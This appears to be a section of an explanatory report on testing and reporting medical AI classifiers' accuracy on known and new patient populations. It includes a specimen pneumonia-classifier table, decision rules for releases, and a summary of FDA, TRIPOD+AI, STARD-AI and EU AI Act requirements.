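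Developers who want separate estimates can calculate the test size from the precision they need. At 80% accuracy, a margin of error of 5 percentage points takes about 250 cases per group, so four groups need 1,000 cases and 20 groups need 5,000. They should choose the groups before seeing the scores, for example because doctors expect a disease to look different in older patients. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises marking such subsets in the test set and collecting the information that identifies them. However, predictions made in advance are often wrong. Marchenko and Somov made 18 predictions about their later experiments, and only five held fully.

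Groups found by searching need to be tested on new cases. Bissoto and colleagues fitted their clusters on 22,263 images and measured accuracy on 22,281 others. They also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the threshold is 0.1%. At 5%, about two or three groups would appear to differ by chance alone. After the correction, 11 of the 15 groups still differed significantly in accuracy from the rest of the images, although all the images came from the same collection.

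Developers could do the same at a new hospital by searching half of the labelled cases for weak groups and scoring those groups on the other half. They need a rule that assigns a patient to a group without knowing whether the classifier was right, which clustering provides. OODSelect picks individual images based on the models' right and wrong answers, so someone would have to work out what the chosen images have in common to get such a rule.

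## What to report and what to decide from it

Testing a classifier on several populations, and on groups within them, can produce dozens of numbers. Most readers need only a short table with one row per population. The people who decide whether to release the classifier also need to decide in advance how they will respond to each possible result.

### A specimen table

Suppose a company trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from three hospitals. In December 2025 it fixed the threshold at 0.42, using validation data from those hospitals. It then tested the classifier on held-out patients and on two new populations.

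| Population | Source and dates | Cases (sites) | Share positive | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy (95% interval) | Gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Held-out patients from the three training hospitals, 2022–2024 | 4,000 (3) | 10% | 85% | 92% | 91.3% (90.4–92.2) | |
| New: other hospitals | Five hospitals in other cities, January–June 2026 | 1,500 (5) | 20% | 70% | 93% | 88.4% (86.8–90.0) | 2.9 points (1.1–4.7) |
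| New: clinic | One clinic with portable machines, March–June 2026 | 200 (1) | 15% | 60% | 80% | 77.0% (71.2–82.8) | 14.3 points (8.4–20.2) |

A note under the table should give the threshold, the date the company set it, and the labelling rule. Without the date, a reader cannot tell whether the company chose the threshold after seeing the new cases.

The source and dates let a reader judge how new each population is. If the five hospitals belonged to the same chain as the training hospitals and used the same scanners, the second row would be much weaker evidence of accuracy on new populations.

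More cases narrow the margin of error, but judging how well the result applies to other hospitals requires testing at more sites. Each of the five hospitals supplied 60 pneumonia cases, and sensitivity ranged from 58% at one to 82% at another. The note should give this range along with the 70% average, because sensitivity at a sixth hospital could easily be far from that average. The clinic had only 30 pneumonia cases, so its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 42% to 75%.

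The case count should also include images that the classifier left unclassified. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives the example of two phone apps that use the same model to detect a skin disease, one of which discards more photos as low quality. Some of the discarded photos may be good pictures of difficult cases, which would make the stricter app appear more accurate. The FDA recommends checking the share of discarded cases and recalculating the score with all of them counted as errors. If the pneumonia classifier had left another 100 images from the five hospitals unclassified, counting them as errors would lower its accuracy there from 88.4% to 82.9%.

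A reader needs to know the share of patients who are positive to interpret accuracy. A program that cleared every patient would be 85% accurate at the clinic, so by that measure the classifier's 77% is worse than using no classifier. The share of positive patients also affects the fraction of alarms that are real, which is 54% at the training hospitals, 71% at the five other hospitals and 35% at the clinic.

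The most serious problem in the table is the drop in sensitivity. Accuracy was only 2.9 points lower at the five hospitals, but the classifier missed 30% of pneumonia cases there, compared with 15% at the training hospitals. If both groups of hospitals had the same share of positives, the accuracy gap would shrink to 0.6 points, but the classifier would still miss cases at twice the rate.

Readers can calculate the gap by subtraction, so that column is mostly a convenience. The gap's interval is harder to calculate and shows whether chance could explain the difference. Here neither interval includes zero, so chance could not explain it.

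### Decisions for four patterns of scores

Whether a score is high enough depends on what the classifier is for. The FDA recommends that companies set performance goals before the test and account for uncertainty, for example by comparing the lower end of the confidence interval with the goal. Suppose a company requires the lower end for sensitivity to be at least 80%. The classifier passes on the known population, with an interval from about 81.5% to 88.5%, but fails on both new populations.

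| Known score | New score | What to do first | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Check the results for each site and group | Release for the kinds of site tested, then monitor |
| High | Low | Find the cause of the gap | Restrict the scope, or delay |
| Low | Low | Improve the classifier or labels on known data | Delay |
| Any | Higher than known | Look for leaks, easier cases and better labels | Wait until the cause is clear |

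**If both scores are high**, the company can release the classifier for hospitals like those it tested and monitor it afterwards. The FDA's draft lists changes to watch for, including changes in the patients, the frequency of the disease, the input data and the behaviour of users. Monitoring accuracy requires labelled images. A random sample of 400 X-rays with 10% positives contains about 40 pneumonia cases, which gives a margin of error of about 11 percentage points on a sensitivity of 85%. A hospital that labelled 400 images a month would need several months to detect a moderate fall in sensitivity.

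**Known high, new low.** The specimen classifier fits this pattern, and the right response depends on the cause, which the developers can investigate with the methods described earlier:

- If the classifier's outputs have shifted but it still ranks patients well, the company can lower the threshold. It could choose the new threshold on three of the five hospitals and test it on the other two, which have 120 pneumonia cases between them. That would measure a sensitivity of 80% to within about 7 points.
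- If the classifier has never seen images like those from the clinic's portable machines, the company needs to collect and label some for training.
- If neither repair is ready, the company can limit the stated use to the three training hospitals. A warning in the manual may not be enough, because the FDA cautions that disclosing a significant risk to some patients may not control it.
- If the company's customers are all new hospitals, there is no useful scope left, and it should delay the release.

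American manufacturers that expect to make repairs after release can describe them in advance. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on how to do this.

A classifier that is 70% accurate on both populations has no gap between its scores, but both scores are too low. Training it on data from the new population is unlikely to fix this, since it does poorly even on the kind of data it trained on. The developers should first check whether doctors agree on the labels and whether the inputs contain enough information. A low score can still justify a release if the alternative is worse. The FDA recommends comparing a device with a clinician, another device or standard care on the same patients. If clinicians catch 60% of cases and the classifier catches 70%, it may be useful despite missing the company's goal.

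Accuracy can be higher on the new population than on the known one by chance, so the developers should first look at the interval for the gap. If chance is an unlikely explanation, they should check for leakage, easier cases and differences in labelling. Leakage would mean that the new population was not new, and they would need another one. If the new cases are easier, the higher score is correct for that population, but the company should not advertise it as the accuracy elsewhere. If the known cases are badly labelled, the known score is too low, and relabelling a sample would reveal this.

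### Why repairs use up a test set

Suppose the company tries 20 adjustments to raise sensitivity at the five hospitals, tests each one on their 300 pneumonia cases and keeps the best. If none of them makes a real difference, the true sensitivity is still 70%, but the best will measure about 75% by chance. The versions will probably miss many of the same patients, which makes this chance gain smaller. With a correlation of 0.5 between their results, the best would measure about 73.5%.

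Even a real improvement may apply only to those hospitals. If the developers correct for a brand of scanner on which the classifier fails, they fix a problem at the five hospitals but learn nothing about a sixth with a different brand. Once the company has trained or tuned the classifier on the five hospitals' data, those hospitals are part of the known population, and the next table should list them there. Jarvis notes that hospitals can use the groups a model serves badly to improve it. That is sensible, but nobody can then measure the improvement on the same cases.

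Using test results to restrict the scope can also bias the estimate from that test set. If the company decided to sell only to hospitals like the three where sensitivity was highest, it could report 76% instead of 70%, but part of the increase would be due to chance. It would be safer to restrict the scope by something the company knew before the test, such as the type of machine, and confirm the result on new cases.

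The FDA advises manufacturers not to adjust a model opportunistically in response to test results. It also asks them to explain any differences between the version they tested and the version they release. A company that expects to fix its model after testing can collect cases from ten outside hospitals, test on five hospitals' cases, and hold back the rest. It can still use the first five hospitals' cases to check later versions. If a new version does much worse on them, something has probably broken, but a better score is not evidence that it will do well elsewhere.

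### What rules and guidelines ask for

As of December 2026, no general American or European rule requires developers to report a classifier's score on known populations alongside its score on new ones. Several rules come close, but only some of them are binding.

In the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) give a 27-item checklist for studies that develop or test medical prediction models. They ask researchers to describe the development and test data separately, give the number and location of the hospitals, and identify any differences between the two datasets in setting, entry criteria, outcome and predictors. They also ask for performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Researchers need to report differences in performance between hospitals only "if examined". The checklist covers reporting, not how to test a model, so a study that tested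 a model only on held-out patients from its own hospital could satisfy it.

STARD-AI is a similar guideline for studies of diagnostic accuracy. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a minimum set of reporting criteria, so it applies to what researchers write about a test and does not require a second test. The first item in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* is that the title or abstract should include at least one measure of accuracy. An abstract with only the score on the known population would meet this item, because it does not specify the population.

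The FDA goes further in its draft, recommending that test data generally come from sites other than those that supplied the development data. It considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. It also recommends reporting results by site, equipment and patient group, all with confidence intervals. A company needs enough patients in a group for a statistically reliable result only if it makes a specific claim about that group.

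A company that followed the draft would report both kinds of score, but in different places, and would not have to report the gap between them. Results on tuning data belong in the software documentation, and results on outside sites belong in the section on performance testing. The draft's sample summary shows how this can confuse readers. A table comparing an invented heart-disease detector with an older device gives a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 83%, without naming the population. The summary gives the same figures for held-out data from the two hospital networks that supplied the training data.

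These recommendations come from a draft that the FDA published in January 2025 and had not finalised by October 2026. FDA guidance is not binding even when final. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the draft is among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months.

The draft also includes an example model card, a short document that describes a model's purpose, data and performance, though the FDA does not require manufacturers to include one. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019 and asked developers to report results separately for different groups, such as people of different ages or skin types, and for combinations of these groups. Their groups were mainly demographic, but a card can also report results for each hospital.

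The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy and documentation requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires these systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, and providers must declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. Article 11 and its annex on technical documentation require providers to record the overall expected accuracy and the accuracy for specific groups of people on whom they intend the system to be used. Article 13 requires the instructions to include performance for such groups only when appropriate. The Act therefore requires some separate scores for groups of people, but it doesn't require separate scores for known and new sources. A provider could report accuracy for men and women from a single hospital without showing how the system performs at another.

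None of these duties applies yet to high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes a July 2026 amendment that delayed them. According to the National Law Review, the date for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Paul, Weiss gives 2 August 2028 as the date for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

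### Objections to reporting separate scores

Nobody can collect cases from next year, or from a hospital that has not yet bought the classifier, so a score from five hospitals may be wrong for a sixth. But developers can often foresee the most important differences. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* gives an invented example of a system that predicts infections after knee replacement. Its developers train it at a private hospital with young, healthy patients, and a public hospital with much sicker patients then adopts it. The developers could have realised that they should test the system at a public hospital without knowing which one would buy it. Monitoring is the only protection against changes that nobody could foresee, such as a new disease.

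Labels are expensive, especially for rare conditions. To measure a sensitivity of 85% to within 5 points, the company needs about 196 pneumonia cases, or roughly 1,960 random X-rays if a tenth are positive. At two minutes per image, one radiologist would need about 65 hours to label them. A smaller test can still detect a large drop in sensitivity. With only 50 positive cases from the new population, the eye-disease classifier's sensitivity there would have had a margin of error of about 14 points, far less than its 53-point fall. Developers with little money for labels can start with a small test and label more cases only if the result is close to their goal.

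Separate scores also make it easy to quote only the better one. The company could advertise its classifier as "91% accurate" and leave out the clinic. Pooling the three test sets would also hide the clinic's result, since the pooled accuracy is 90.0%, almost as high. Journals, regulators and buyers should instead insist that every accuracy figure be reported with its population, in the abstract and the advertisement as well as the table. A buyer who sees an accuracy figure with no population attached should assume it describes the known population.
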